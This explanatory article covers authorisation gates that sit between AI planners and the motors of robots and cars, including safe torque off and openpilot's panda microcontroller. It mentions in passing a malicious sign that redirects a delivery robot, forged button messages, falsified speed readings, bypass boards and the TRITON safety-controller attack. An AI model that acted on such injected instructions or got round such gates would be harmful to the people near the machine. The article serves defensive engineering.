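# Authorisation gates on robot actuators: blocking unauthorised physical actions before they happen

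## What an authorisation gate is and how it differs from detecting harm

An authorisation gate is a component between a machine's planner, the software that decides what the machine should do, and its actuators, the parts that do it. The planner is now often an AI model. Actuators turn signals into physical action, and include motors, brakes, steering racks and hydraulic valves. The gate lets a command through only if somebody entitled to permit that command has done so. Planners make mistakes and attackers can trick them, but a bad command does no physical damage until it reaches an actuator, so a check in between can stop it in time.

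### From planner to motor

A robot's command path is the chain of software, networks and electronics that turns a plan into movement. When a warehouse robot has to reach a pallet, its planner, which may run on board or on a distant server, works out a route and proposes a velocity, say 1.2 metres per second straight ahead. Middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs, passes the proposal to a motion controller, which converts it into a speed for each wheel. A driver program then sends those speeds over the robot's internal wiring, often a CAN bus (Controller Area Network, shared wires that a car's electronic units also use to exchange short messages). Finally, a motor drive, a box of power electronics, switches battery current into the motor's windings in rapid pulses, and the wheels turn.

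A gate can sit wherever one layer of the system hands over to the next. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in AI-driven machines, describes four layers: cloud services and data, decision algorithms, operating system and middleware, and physical hardware. Network connections link the first layer to the second, middleware messages link the second to the third, and drivers and bus signals link the third to the fourth.

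A gate's position determines what it can check and whether commands can bypass it. Next to the planner, a gate can check the destination or the object to pick up, but any software between the gate and the motors can still change the command or send its own. A gate right beside the motor drive examines every command, but it receives only wheel speeds or currents, and nobody can tell from a wheel speed whether the robot is heading for the right room.

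Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that robots need both a "decision gate" and an "action gate". The decision gate screens plans and sends rejected ones back for another attempt. The action gate is a safety filter, a component that alters or limits control commands to keep the result within physical limits. In their example of handing over a knife, a filter on force and speed cannot recognise the context that makes the handover dangerous, while software that reasons about meaning cannot act fast enough to prevent a collision. They argue that training the planner to behave well cannot replace either gate, because training leaves no barrier between a bad decision and its execution. The lowest-level and least selective barrier is safe torque off, a function that removes an industrial motor's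 ability to produce force regardless of the command.

### Authentic, authorised, safe

A command's authenticity, authorisation and physical safety are easy to confuse. A command is authentic if it came unaltered from the sender it names. It is authorised if someone with the right to do so permitted that action on that machine at that time.

Computer security has distinguished authentication from authorisation for half a century. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting access. In its example, an airline reservation agent is allowed to make and cancel bookings, but the airline may not want that agent to print the whole passenger list. The computer can then refuse to print the list even after it has verified the agent's identity.

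Physical safety is separate from authorisation, as an example in *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) shows. A user sends a delivery robot with a package from Desk A to Room 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a malicious sign giving Room 103 as the new destination. The robot drives there without hitting anything or exceeding the speed limit. A collision check passes the whole trip, even though the user never approved a delivery to Room 103.

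In their definitions, safety is a function *S*(*s*, *a*) of the state *s* of the robot and its surroundings and the action *a*, and it equals 1 when the action is safe in that state. An action *a* is authorised under mission *M* when *a* ∈ Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *t*), the set of actions that the mission permits in state *s* at time *t*. Neither condition implies the other. Only authorisation depends on time, so a permission can expire at half past two even though the robot, the corridor and the proposed movement have not changed.

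Conversely, an authorised action can still cause harm. An operator can authorise the trip to Room 101, and a visitor can then step into the robot's path. So a gate that checks permission does not replace a safety filter.

Chepuri and Srivastava build their gate on signed missions, a form of signed permission. Each is a digital message stating what is allowed, with a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it and that nobody has altered it. They add that a signature does not prove that a mission is safe or correctly written. For example, if an operator signs a permission for a robot to go anywhere in the building, the signature is valid but the gate blocks almost nothing.

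### Prevention, detection and the time to stop

The alternative to a gate is to let commands through, watch what happens and step in when something goes wrong. For information this can be good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss "compromise recording", a reliable record that someone has broken in, which can sometimes stand in for a stronger lock. An army that knows the enemy has read its tactical plan can draw up another plan. There is no equivalent for a crushed hand. Detection on a physical machine has to end in a stop, and the stop has to come in time:

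time to detect + time to react + time to stop < time to harm

For a moving machine the comparison is easier in distances, because the machine slows down as it brakes. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of research on checking machine actions before execution, works through it for a robot in a warehouse aisle. The distance the robot needs is

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) + margin

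where *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay between sensing something and acting on it, and *a* the braking deceleration. At 1.2 m/s with a delay of 0.25 s, the robot covers 0.30 m before the brakes bite. Braking at 1.6 m/s² takes another 0.45 m. With a safety margin of 0.20 m the total is 0.95 m. Something in the aisle blocks the sensors' view, and only 0.8 m is reliably clear. The command should not go ahead as it stands.

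Without the margin, the robot needs 0.75 m to stop, so the calculation has it stopping with five centimetres to spare. But if the delay grows from 0.25 to 0.30 s, it needs 0.81 m and would collide. The margin allows for a small error in one of the other figures.

If the robot is already travelling at 1.2 m/s when it detects an obstacle 0.7 m ahead, it will hit the obstacle even if the detector is right and the brakes work perfectly, because it is too late for any decision to prevent the collision. A gate acts earlier and can refuse the speed before the robot reaches it.

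In Or's list, such a check can return five decisions: authorise, modify, block, fall back or escalate. In the warehouse, authorising passes the 1.2 m/s command unchanged. Modifying it might mean capping the speed at about 1.04 m/s, at which the stopping distance, including the margin, just fits into 0.8 m. Blocking stops the command. Falling back replaces it with something else, such as a backup controller or a move to the safe state. The safe state is the condition a machine goes to when a gate refuses a command or permission ends; for this robot, it is standing still with its brakes on. Escalating hands the decision to a person. Or's use of "authorisation" covers all of this, including braking distance. Chepuri and Srivastava reserve the word for what the user permitted, which is more useful because it distinguishes entering the wrong room from causing a collision.

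Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field. The company has an obvious interest in the review's main finding, that no existing line of research supplies a complete check between an opaque AI model and the hardware. The review also tests no gate of its own. None of this affects the stopping-distance arithmetic.

A gate must also act in time, because a correct block that arrives after the machine has committed to a movement is, as Or observes, insufficient in practice. The review proposes measuring separately the share of invalid commands on which a gate intervenes and the share on which it intervenes before the point of commitment. If a gate flags 98 of 100 invalid commands but flags eight of them too late, it scores 98% on the first measure and 90% on the second. The second figure is the one that matters for the safety of people nearby. A third rate measures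 false denials, in which the gate refuses permitted commands, because a gate that instantly refused everything would otherwise score perfectly.

### Tamper-proof, always invoked, small

The standard requirements for a gate date back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report on how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Anderson's panel worried that a legitimate user might write a program to take over the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Because this definition already includes devices, it is easy to extend to a robot's motors.

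Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer of the time, fell short of these requirements. A hardware check confined each user's program to its own memory. To read or write anything outside that memory, the program called on the operating system, and the hardware suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism would have made the mechanism too large to test completely, because the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

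Saltzer and Schroeder called the second of Anderson's requirements complete mediation, and said it applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. On a robot, that includes the technician's laptop, the hand-held controller, software updates and restarts after a fault. A gate that checks the planner's commands but none of these can be bypassed through any of them. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the owner has since revoked a permission, meaning withdrawn it before it expired, the remembered result is wrong.

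Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that a system list what is permitted and refuse everything else. A mistake in such a list usually causes an unwanted refusal that somebody complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, and in normal use nobody may notice. They could call refusal "a safe situation" because they were writing about access to stored information, but refusal may not be safe for a drone in the air or a car on a motorway. According to Or, a safe stop, a handover to a person and a backup controller must each meet specific conditions before they count as safe.

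A bypass is also hard to detect from the gate itself. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that if a command can reach the hardware by an unobserved path, the records of the normal path look the same whether the machine ran safely or something bypassed the gate. A clean log is therefore weak evidence that the machine ran safely. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for releasing high-risk AI actions, treats complete mediation, protection of the checking component and the absence of other paths as assumptions about each installation. Whoever wires up the machine has to make these assumptions true, because no rule inside the gate can.

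When engineers call it impossible for an unpermitted command to reach the motor, they mean it is impossible as long as the trusted base, which is everything the guarantee depends on, works correctly and stays uncompromised. Anderson stated that the reference monitor depends on reliable identification of every user, physical protection of the equipment, protected communications and working hardware. Cryptography does not remove all of these assumptions. Chepuri and Srivastava use "negligible" in its mathematical sense for the chance that an attacker with feasible computing power forges a signature, and they warn that the term does not describe perception errors, location errors or software bugs. A robot whose positioning software confuses two rooms can deliver to the wrong one under a valid permission.

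Or's warehouse example has the same problem. The instruction to go to the pallet is harmless, and the planner's command fits the task. If the motion controller treats an out-of-date map as current, it may accept the command too, and the robot then drives at full speed into an aisle that is no longer clear. Or calls this a silent failure because nothing has crashed and no alarm has sounded.

Testing can only partly close the gap. Anderson's panel studied the "tiger teams" that attacked military computers to find their weaknesses. It concluded that such a team can reveal flaws, but that its failure to break in would leave the system's security unknown. No team that the panel knew of had yet failed. The underlying reason, according to Saltzer and Schroeder, is that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it requires showing that the designers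 anticipated every possible threat. A report that a gate stopped every attack in a trial therefore does not prove that the gate would stop every unauthorised action.

### Failure rates

Engineers do have failure rates for one part of the trusted base, the hardware. Functional safety is the discipline of making protective functions fail dangerously only at a known, very low rate. Engineers work out this rate for each safety function, which is a protective function that a machine's safety case relies on, such as cutting motor power when someone opens the fence around a robot. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes a failure as dangerous when the system can no longer carry out the safety function correctly. An authorisation gate fails dangerously if it jams and lets everything through, whereas one that jams and refuses everything is a nuisance, at least on a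 machine that can safely stand still.

Two international standards sort safety functions into bands by their average number of dangerous failures per hour. ISO 13849-1, for machinery, has performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems generally, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. The hourly bands below come from *PL (Performance Level)*, a guide to the machinery standard by the sensor maker Keyence. The last column converts them into the chance of at least one dangerous failure in a year of continuous running.

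| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching SIL | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 8% to 58% |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 2.6% to 8% |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.9% to 2.6% |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.09% to 0.9% |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.009% to 0.09% |

A safety function on the border between levels c and d has a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance of a dangerous failure in a year is about 8,760 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.00876, or 0.9%. Out of a thousand such machines running day and night, eight or nine would lose their protective function within the year. For larger rates, simple multiplication overstates the chance, and the exact formula is 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>, where λ is the hourly rate and *t* is the number of hours. This formula assumes that the rate stays constant, as do the models in ISO's draft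 report on calculating these rates, and users are responsible for verifying that the assumption suits their system.

Failure rates add up along a chain, as Schneider Electric explains, and the total has to stay under the ceiling. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists a safety laser scanner at 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, which puts it in level d and SIL 2. Connecting it to one of the company's safety relays, rated at 4.62 × 10⁻⁹ and well within level e's limit, gives a total of about 1.65 × 10⁻⁷, almost all of it from the scanner. Similarly, a gate with excellent electronics but a mediocre sensor is a mediocre safety function.

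AI planners are very far from achieving these rates. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, consider a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes, or one about every 14 minutes. Most of these would presumably hurt nobody, so the figure is not directly comparable with a rate of dangerous failures. But if the gate on such a robot failed dangerously, the next mistake would typically reach the motors within a quarter of an hour. For mistakes the gate can recognise, how often one gets through therefore depends mainly on the gate's failure rate and the speed of its repair. A planner that was right 99.9% of the time would hardly change that frequency.

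These figures do not cover attacks. A performance level describes how well a control system performs its safety function "under foreseeable conditions", according to the definition IDEC quotes, and certification rests largely on statistics about how often parts wear out or break. Those statistics do not apply to the theft of signing keys, which does not happen at a constant hourly rate. Feng and colleagues note that safety traditionally deals with random faults and security with deliberate acts, but that the two overlap in machines like these. For example, a laser pulse that blinds a robot's distance sensor is both an attack and a collision hazard. A gate built to level e will accept a command signed with a stolen key as dependably as one signed by the key's rightful holder.

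## Cutting motor power in industrial robots

Industrial robots have long had a gate called safe torque off (STO), which checks no signatures and reads no commands. It is a good baseline for the gates on cars, drones and AI-planned robots because it is about as simple as a gate can be and manufacturers publish its failure rates.

### How safe torque off works

The motors in most industrial robots turn because a rotating magnetic field pulls the rotor round. A guide to safe motor drives from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation, describes how the drive produces this field from mains electricity. A rectifier converts the alternating mains current into direct current, and a capacitor smooths and stores it. Transistors acting as fast switches, typically six, then connect the motor's three windings to this supply. The three upper transistors lead to its positive side and the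 three lower ones to its negative side. Current flows only when an upper and a lower transistor are on together, entering through one winding and leaving through another. A microprocessor in the drive calculates the switching pattern, and the field turns as the pattern moves round the windings.

The processor runs on a few volts and the transistors switch several hundred, so the pulses have to cross an insulating gap. Many drives use optocouplers for this, in which a small light source on one side signals to a light sensor on the other. STO acts at this gap. In one design that DGUV describes, the first channel cuts the supply voltage to the optocouplers for the upper transistors, and the second channel does the same for the lower transistors. An optocoupler without a supply transmits nothing, so the transistors stay off even if the processor keeps producing pulses.

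Either channel of safe torque off (STO) can cut motor torque alone, because current must pass through both an upper and a lower transistor. Once STO has acted, no software command can produce torque, because software controls only the pulses, while the supply voltage depends on separate wires from a door switch or an emergency-stop button. Ordinary drives also have a "controller enable" input that makes the processor stop generating pulses. This also stops the motor, but the signal passes through a single processor, so DGUV rates this method no higher than performance level b.

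Hardware faults could in principle turn the motor even when software cannot. DGUV rules out interference or a broken component in the power stage generating the pattern needed to turn the motor by chance, because the pattern is too complex. A transistor that fails as a short circuit usually blows a fuse or destroys its neighbours, and the drive stops working. The motor can still jerk if certain pairs of transistors fail at the same moment, twisting the rotor by up to half a turn divided by the motor's number of pole pairs. With four pole pairs that is 45°, and behind a 100:1 gearbox the robot's joint moves less than half a degree. On a milling machine without such a gearbox, a jerk could injure someone clamping the cutter by hand, so DGUV advises adding a mechanical brake.

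In a drive from the American company Aerotech, the motor can run only while both inputs receive about 24 volts, according to the company's *Safe Torque Off Input (STO)*. A cut cable or a dead power supply therefore stops the machine, just as the emergency button does. The wiring implements the refusal by default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

STO also does well on Anderson's three requirements. Every pulse has to cross the optocouplers, and the circuit is small enough for engineers to analyse fault by fault. It is tamper-proof against software, but not against someone with physical access to the drive. Aerotech warns that its drive may come with a bypass board that defeats STO, and the installer has to remove this board before STO can cut motor power.

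### Failure rates and tests

Published rates of dangerous STO failures are very low. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Safety characteristics* lists 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for one drive, and ABB's *Safe torque off function* lists 2.89 × 10⁻⁹ for another. Aerotech promises a rate below 3 × 10⁻⁹. All three are less than a third of the lowest rate in the level e range.

At a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that a drive loses its STO function during a 20-year service life (175,200 hours) is about 0.05%. In a factory with 6,000 such drives, one would lose the function about every six years on average. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because the loss matters only if someone needs the function before a test reveals the fault.

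The figures cover only the drive. DGUV calls STO a "sub-function" because the complete safety function starts at the sensor or switch that triggers it. A person at a large machine may also be within reach of as many as 20 hazardous movements, and the failure rates for all of them add up. Twenty drives at 3 × 10⁻⁹ total 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is still within level e but takes up more than half of the failure rate that level allows, and this total doesn't include any door switches.

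ABB's figure applies only if the installer uses both channels. Aerotech warns that loose strands must not connect the two input wires, because a channel that should have lost its voltage can then draw it from the other. The drive does not check the external wiring for this fault.

Redundancy also hides faults. If the first channel sticks in the "on" position, the second still stops the motor and nobody notices anything until the second one fails too. Regular tests have to find the first fault before then. For channels that nobody can test without interrupting the machine, DGUV gives the longest intervals that IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for safety functions in drives, accepts:

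| Level | Design | Longest interval between tests |
|---|---|---|
| d | Category 3 | One year |
| e | Category 3 | Three months |
| e | Category 4 | One day |

In both categories, a single fault cannot defeat the function. A Category 4 design also has to withstand a build-up of undetected faults. DGUV says the machine's control system has to call for these tests and prevent further operation if one is overdue, so that testing does not depend on anyone's memory. Mechanical contacts need more frequent testing than transistors. ABB allows up to 20 years between full proof tests of its STO circuit if the function is used frequently, but passes on a recommendation from European certification bodies to test level e systems with electromechanical outputs, such as relays, every month.

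### The enabling switch

In normal production a fence surrounds the robot, and opening its door triggers the stop. This does not protect a technician who has to stand inside the fence and guide the arm through a new task, because the robot has to move while the door is open.

The usual substitute is a three-position enabling switch on the teach pendant, the technician's hand-held controller. According to IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?*, the contact is open and the robot cannot move when the technician is not touching the switch. A light squeeze closes the contact and permits movement. A hard squeeze opens it again and stops the robot.

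The switch has a third position because some people let go when frightened and others clench, and nobody can predict which they will do. With a two-position switch, a technician who clenched would keep the robot running. When the hand relaxes after clenching, the switch travels back through the middle position, but the contact stays off so that the robot is not briefly re-enabled.

DGUV requires that the enabling switch alone does not start any movement. The technician has to give a separate command through another device, such as a direction button. Permission lasts only while the technician grips the switch, so revoking it requires no message, network connection or list of cancelled permissions. According to IDEC, enabling switches in robot systems normally have to meet performance level d with Category 3, the same high standard as the door switches they replace.

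But the technician consents to movement in general, not to any particular movement. If the arm moves in the wrong direction, it keeps going until the technician reacts. At 0.25 m/s, the arm travels 12.5 cm before the stop begins if the technician takes half a second to let go. DGUV therefore wants such work done under reduced risk, for example with a limited speed or a restricted range of movement.

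### Three ways to stop

Safe torque off (STO) is better at keeping a motor still than at stopping one. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes its purpose as helping to prevent an unintended start, and a motor that is already running coasts when STO is activated. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What happens | Power to the motor afterwards |
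|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes at once | Off |
| 1 | The drive slows the motor to a standstill, then power goes | Off |
| 2 | The drive slows the motor to a standstill and holds it there | On |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but it doesn't control the arm's path. On the arms covered by Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed route, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on that route. If the programmer chose the route to go around a clamp or a workpiece, a category 0 stop could cause a collision that the slower category 1 stop would avoid.

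Category 1 relies on the drive and its software working during the stop. In the simplest version, a timer cuts the power after a fixed delay, without checking whether the motor is slowing down. DGUV warns that a faulty drive could fail to brake, or in the worst case accelerate, until the timer runs out. On Aerotech's drive the delay is 450 to 550 milliseconds, in which an axis moving at 1 m/s that fails to slow down covers about half a metre. Aerotech tells users to leave the software's controlled stop out of their safety calculations because the software has no safety rating. Software commands can therefore still produce torque until the pulses stop reaching the transistors, which on this drive is up to 0.55 seconds after somebody presses the button.

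A better version compares the motor's actual speed with the expected deceleration and cuts the power as soon as they diverge. DGUV considers this essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum weighs tons and can break loose if unbalanced. A faulty drive that sped up the drum instead of braking it would be disastrous.

A category 2 stop suits a machinist who has to measure a part halfway through a job, when cutting power would lose the exact position. The motor stays powered, and a monitor triggers safe torque off (STO) if the motor moves. The standard does not permit category 2 for an emergency stop.

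Drives can also monitor limits on speed, position, torque and direction. These functions are more selective than STO, but unlike STO they need continuous calculation, which DGUV says generally takes two processors that check each other's data. They also react only after a violation has begun. When an axis passes its position limit, the monitor takes time to detect it and the motor takes more time to coast to a halt, so engineers have to set the limit short of the real boundary. Almost any change that would make STO more selective would put software back into the trusted base.

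### Loads that fall

Removing power from a motor also removes the force that was holding up its load. Robot arms and lifting axes have holding brakes for this, in which springs press the brake shut when its current stops. The springs take time to act. One servo-motor manual, in its section *Holding Brakes*, lists 100 milliseconds for the brake to apply. In that time an unsupported load falls

*h* = ½*gt*² = ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m

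or about 5 cm, and it is then moving at almost 1 m/s. If the arm was already lowering the load at 0.5 m/s, the drop is about 10 cm. Friction and gearing slow a real load down, so free fall is a pessimistic assumption. The time matters a great deal, because the distance grows with its square. Schneider Electric lists brakes that close in 6 to 50 milliseconds, which would limit the fall from rest to between 0.2 mm and 1.2 cm.

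Kollmorgen's *AKD2G Controlled Stop and Holding Brake Timing* (2023), a support note from a drive manufacturer, warns that after safe torque off (STO) the holding brake will probably be unable to stop a falling load. Engineers design these brakes to hold a load that is already still. If one closes on a moving motor, its friction surfaces start to glaze and it permanently loses some of its grip, so an emergency stop can leave the robot less able to hold its load the next time.

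A controlled stop avoids this because the drive slows the motor and closes the brake before switching off the power. In *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), which covers jointed-arm robots as well as vertical lifts, DGUV prefers category 1 stops for this reason where the risk assessment allows them. But a power cut can happen at any time, and some drives then lose all control of the motor. Brakes also wear or get oil on them. DGUV wants the machine to test a single brake automatically at least every eight hours or once a shift. Where people regularly have to work underneath the load, it asks for a redundant device to prevent a fall.

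Cutting motor power may be the most dangerous response for a robot that has to balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that a humanoid without motor power falls over, which could do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. ISO is drafting a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a trained model that estimates whether the robot can stop safely from its current posture and switches to a damping mode if it can't. This may well produce fewer bad falls, but it relies on a learned estimate where an industrial arm relies on a few optocouplers. Loaded excavators also need more than a power cut to stop safely.

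### Permitted movement, wrong task

While both STO inputs have their 24 volts, the transistors follow any pattern the processor produces. The circuit can only allow or block movement, and it has no information about who sent a command or what the command was for. If somebody loads the wrong program into a welding robot, the robot can weld brackets to the wrong side of every car body on the line without triggering STO, as long as the fence is closed, nobody is inside and the arm stays within its speed limit.

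A gate that could block these movements would need information about the task, so in practice it would have to be a programmable device. Such devices can be attacked even when they are used only for protection, as happened in 2017.

The TRITON malware attack targeted a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, where a separate layer of safety controllers was meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. The attackers moved through the plant's networks to the safety system and altered the controllers' built-in software, which gave them complete remote control of the system. They could then have caused serious damage and deaths if the plant had entered a dangerous condition and the shutdown had failed.

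That did not happen, because the malware contained bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into its safe state. Investigators looking into the unexplained shutdown then discovered the intruders. The controllers' fault detection helped, but it caught mistakes that more careful attackers might not make. The manufacturer released a corrected version in June 2018. Nearly four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and that someone could design a similar attack against other makes.

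A hard-wired STO circuit has no software for an attacker to rewrite. An attacker needs physical access to defeat it, for example by fitting a bypass board or connecting two wires. An emergency-stop button that interrupts both channels directly cuts the motor's power even when an attacker controls every computer in the robot cell.

Many robot cells, however, have a programmable safety controller between the buttons and the drives, because it can combine signals from many doors, scanners and switches. An attacker who took over that controller could keep both inputs at 24 volts, so that the STO circuit would not cut motor power even though it was working correctly. The FBI's advice to plants is largely to restore physical barriers around these controllers. It recommends isolated networks, locked cabinets, regular audits of the physical keys that set a controller's operating mode, and an alarm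 whenever someone switches a controller into programming mode.

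## Command gates in assisted and driverless cars: openpilot and Autoware

A car on a motorway needs a more selective gate than safe torque off, because losing its steering and brakes would be more dangerous than most bad commands. The gate has to check commands individually and block only some of them, which takes software. Carmakers rarely publish that software, but two open-source projects do. openpilot, from the American company comma.ai, adds driver assistance to ordinary cars. It steers within the lane and controls the distance to the car in front while the driver supervises. Autoware is a software platform for vehicles that may have no driver.

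### The microcontroller between openpilot and the car

openpilot's planner runs on a small computer behind the windscreen. It can control the car because most models since 2016 have steering, brakes and an accelerator that respond to electronic commands from the factory's own lane-keeping and cruise-control systems. According to the documentation of *opendbc*, comma.ai's library for communicating with cars, a wiring harness splits one of the car's CAN buses so that openpilot can send its own commands in place of the factory system's. These commands pass through the panda, a separate microcontroller with rules for each make of car. The panda is the authorisation gate.

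At power-up the panda sends nothing. Software has to select a safety mode, normally the one for that make of car, before any message can pass. Developers have a mode that lets everything through, but comma.ai disables it in the released firmware, so anyone who wants it has to compile and install their own build.

Once a mode is active, the variable `controls_allowed` determines whether steering, accelerator and brake commands reach the car. An older comma.ai blog post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains that the driver grants this permission by engaging cruise control and withdraws it by cancelling cruise control. Pressing the brake pedal must always end the permission immediately. Once permission ends, the panda drops any commands openpilot sends.

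Like a technician holding an enabling switch, the driver permits movement in general rather than a particular manoeuvre. But the driver doesn't have to keep hold of anything, so one press of a button can permit hours of driving, and falling asleep doesn't withdraw the permission.

The panda reads button presses from messages on the car's network, so comma.ai has to make sure that openpilot can't gain permission by imitating them. *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common* contains checks for this. On Hyundai models whose factory system still controls the speed, permission begins only if cruise control reports switching on shortly after the driver pressed a suitable button. openpilot may imitate the cancel button whenever cruise control is on, and the resume button only while it already has permission. It may never imitate the set button.

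The panda also checks some of the readings it relies on. On Ford cars it compares two sources for the car's speed, and ends the permission if they differ by more than 2 m/s. A checksum in each message reveals accidental corruption, but another device on the network can also calculate a correct checksum, so a forged button press looks the same as a real one unless the car authenticates its internal messages cryptographically.

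### Limits based on a driver's reactions

With permission alone, a faulty planner could still wrench the wheel to one side. comma.ai's current *Safety* page therefore sets two requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. (In earlier versions the accelerator pedal ended the permission as well.)

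In 2018 comma.ai published limits of 2 m/s² for acceleration and −3.5 m/s² for braking. Its current page gives no figures but refers to ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control, from which comma.ai's code takes the −3.5 m/s² limit. The published limits still describe the design, but the code allows slightly harder braking on General Motors cars, because openpilot regulates the deceleration itself on those cars.

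For steering, the page says that the limits correspond to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move the car 1 m sideways. If the sideways acceleration *a* is constant, then

1 = ½ × *a* × 0.9², so *a* ≈ 2.5 m/s²

From these figures one can work out what happens if openpilot sends the worst command that the panda allows and the driver takes a while to respond:

| Delay before the driver responds | Movement sideways | Speed gained at 2 m/s² | Speed lost at −3.5 m/s² |
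|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 3.6 km/h | 6.3 km/h |
| 0.9 s | 1.0 m | 6.5 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 2.8 m | 11 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 4.9 m | 14 km/h | 25 km/h |

The steering limit leaves the driver much less time to react than the speed limits do. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m on either side, so at that limit it reaches the line after about 0.8 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel may correct the steering in time. If the driver glanced at a phone for two seconds, the car would be in the next lane.

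When a command exceeds a limit, the panda drops the message, whereas a safety filter would reduce the command to an acceptable value. On some cars, the panda also compares commands with what the car is doing. Ford's steering commands specify a curvature, the inverse of the turn's radius. Above 36 km/h, the panda drops any command whose curvature differs from the measured curvature by more than about 0.002 per metre. Sideways acceleration is speed squared times curvature, so at 30 m/s this limit allows a sudden change of roughly 900 × 0.002 = 1.8 m/s².

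Limits on commands can also block necessary ones. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking at 3.5 m/s² takes 129 m, while braking at 8 m/s², which a car can manage on a dry road, takes 56 m. comma.ai warns on its *Limitations* page that openpilot may not stop in time when the car in front stops suddenly. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found that adaptive cruise control in general has the same problem, because a cap on deceleration can leave dangerously small gaps between cars or cause crashes. Drivers can always brake harder themselves. On Ford cars, the panda also rejects any message that would make the brakes ignore the factory's automatic emergency braking.

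The car's power-steering unit has its own limits, separate from the panda's. comma.ai uses only the commands that the manufacturer provided for driver assistance, because the steering unit restricts their torque. Many cars also accept parking commands, which allow far more torque on the assumption that the car is barely moving. The unit's limits depend on a speed reading that another device on the network can falsify. If that device reported 5 mph while the car was at motorway speed, the wheel could turn faster than any driver could react. comma.ai's engineers tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip and feared that the car would flip.

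### Tests and modified copies

comma.ai writes the panda's safety code to MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that bans error-prone constructions in the programming language C. An automatic checker looks for violations, and comma.ai deliberately plants some to confirm that the checker finds them. The compiler treats its warnings as errors. Each supported car variant has its own tests, which together must run every line of the safety code.

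Running every line is a weak requirement on its own, since a test can execute a comparison without revealing a mistyped limit. comma.ai's tests also check the limits. The test for braking on Ford cars tries 190 values between −5.5 and 4 m/s², with and without permission. To pass, the panda must always accept zero, and must accept any other value only if permission is on and the value is within the limits.

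Other tests use real hardware. The panda's documentation, *Welcome to panda*, lists checks that pandas receive, send and forward messages correctly on every bus. *openpilot Documentation* describes a "testing closet" where, in 2024, comma.ai also kept ten of its driving computers continuously replaying recorded drives. Together, these tests are good evidence that the panda applies its rules as written, but they do not provide a rate of dangerous hardware failures like those that manufacturers publish for safe torque off. comma.ai has said that power steering requires ASIL D, the strictest level in the car-safety standard ISO 26262, and that the panda does not meet it.

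Because the code is open, anyone can also change the rules. comma.ai forbids modified copies, known as forks, from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. A fork that changes the panda's safety code can't use the openpilot trademark and must keep and pass the full set of tests. comma.ai bans violators and their users from its servers.

sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, a list from one of the larger forks, forbids any change that would let openpilot keep controlling the speed after the driver presses the brake. It also forbids resuming speed control automatically when the driver releases the pedal. As worded, these two rules cover acceleration and braking but not steering, so they are narrower than comma.ai's original principle that the brake ends all permission. And a server ban does not stop a car. Someone who installs firmware without limits can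 still drive with it, so the panda's trusted base includes everyone who is able to replace its software.

### Does safety depend on the neural network?

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* claims that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on its neural network or on anything else that runs on the driving computer. Users may therefore experiment with the planner as long as they do not modify the panda or the driver monitoring.

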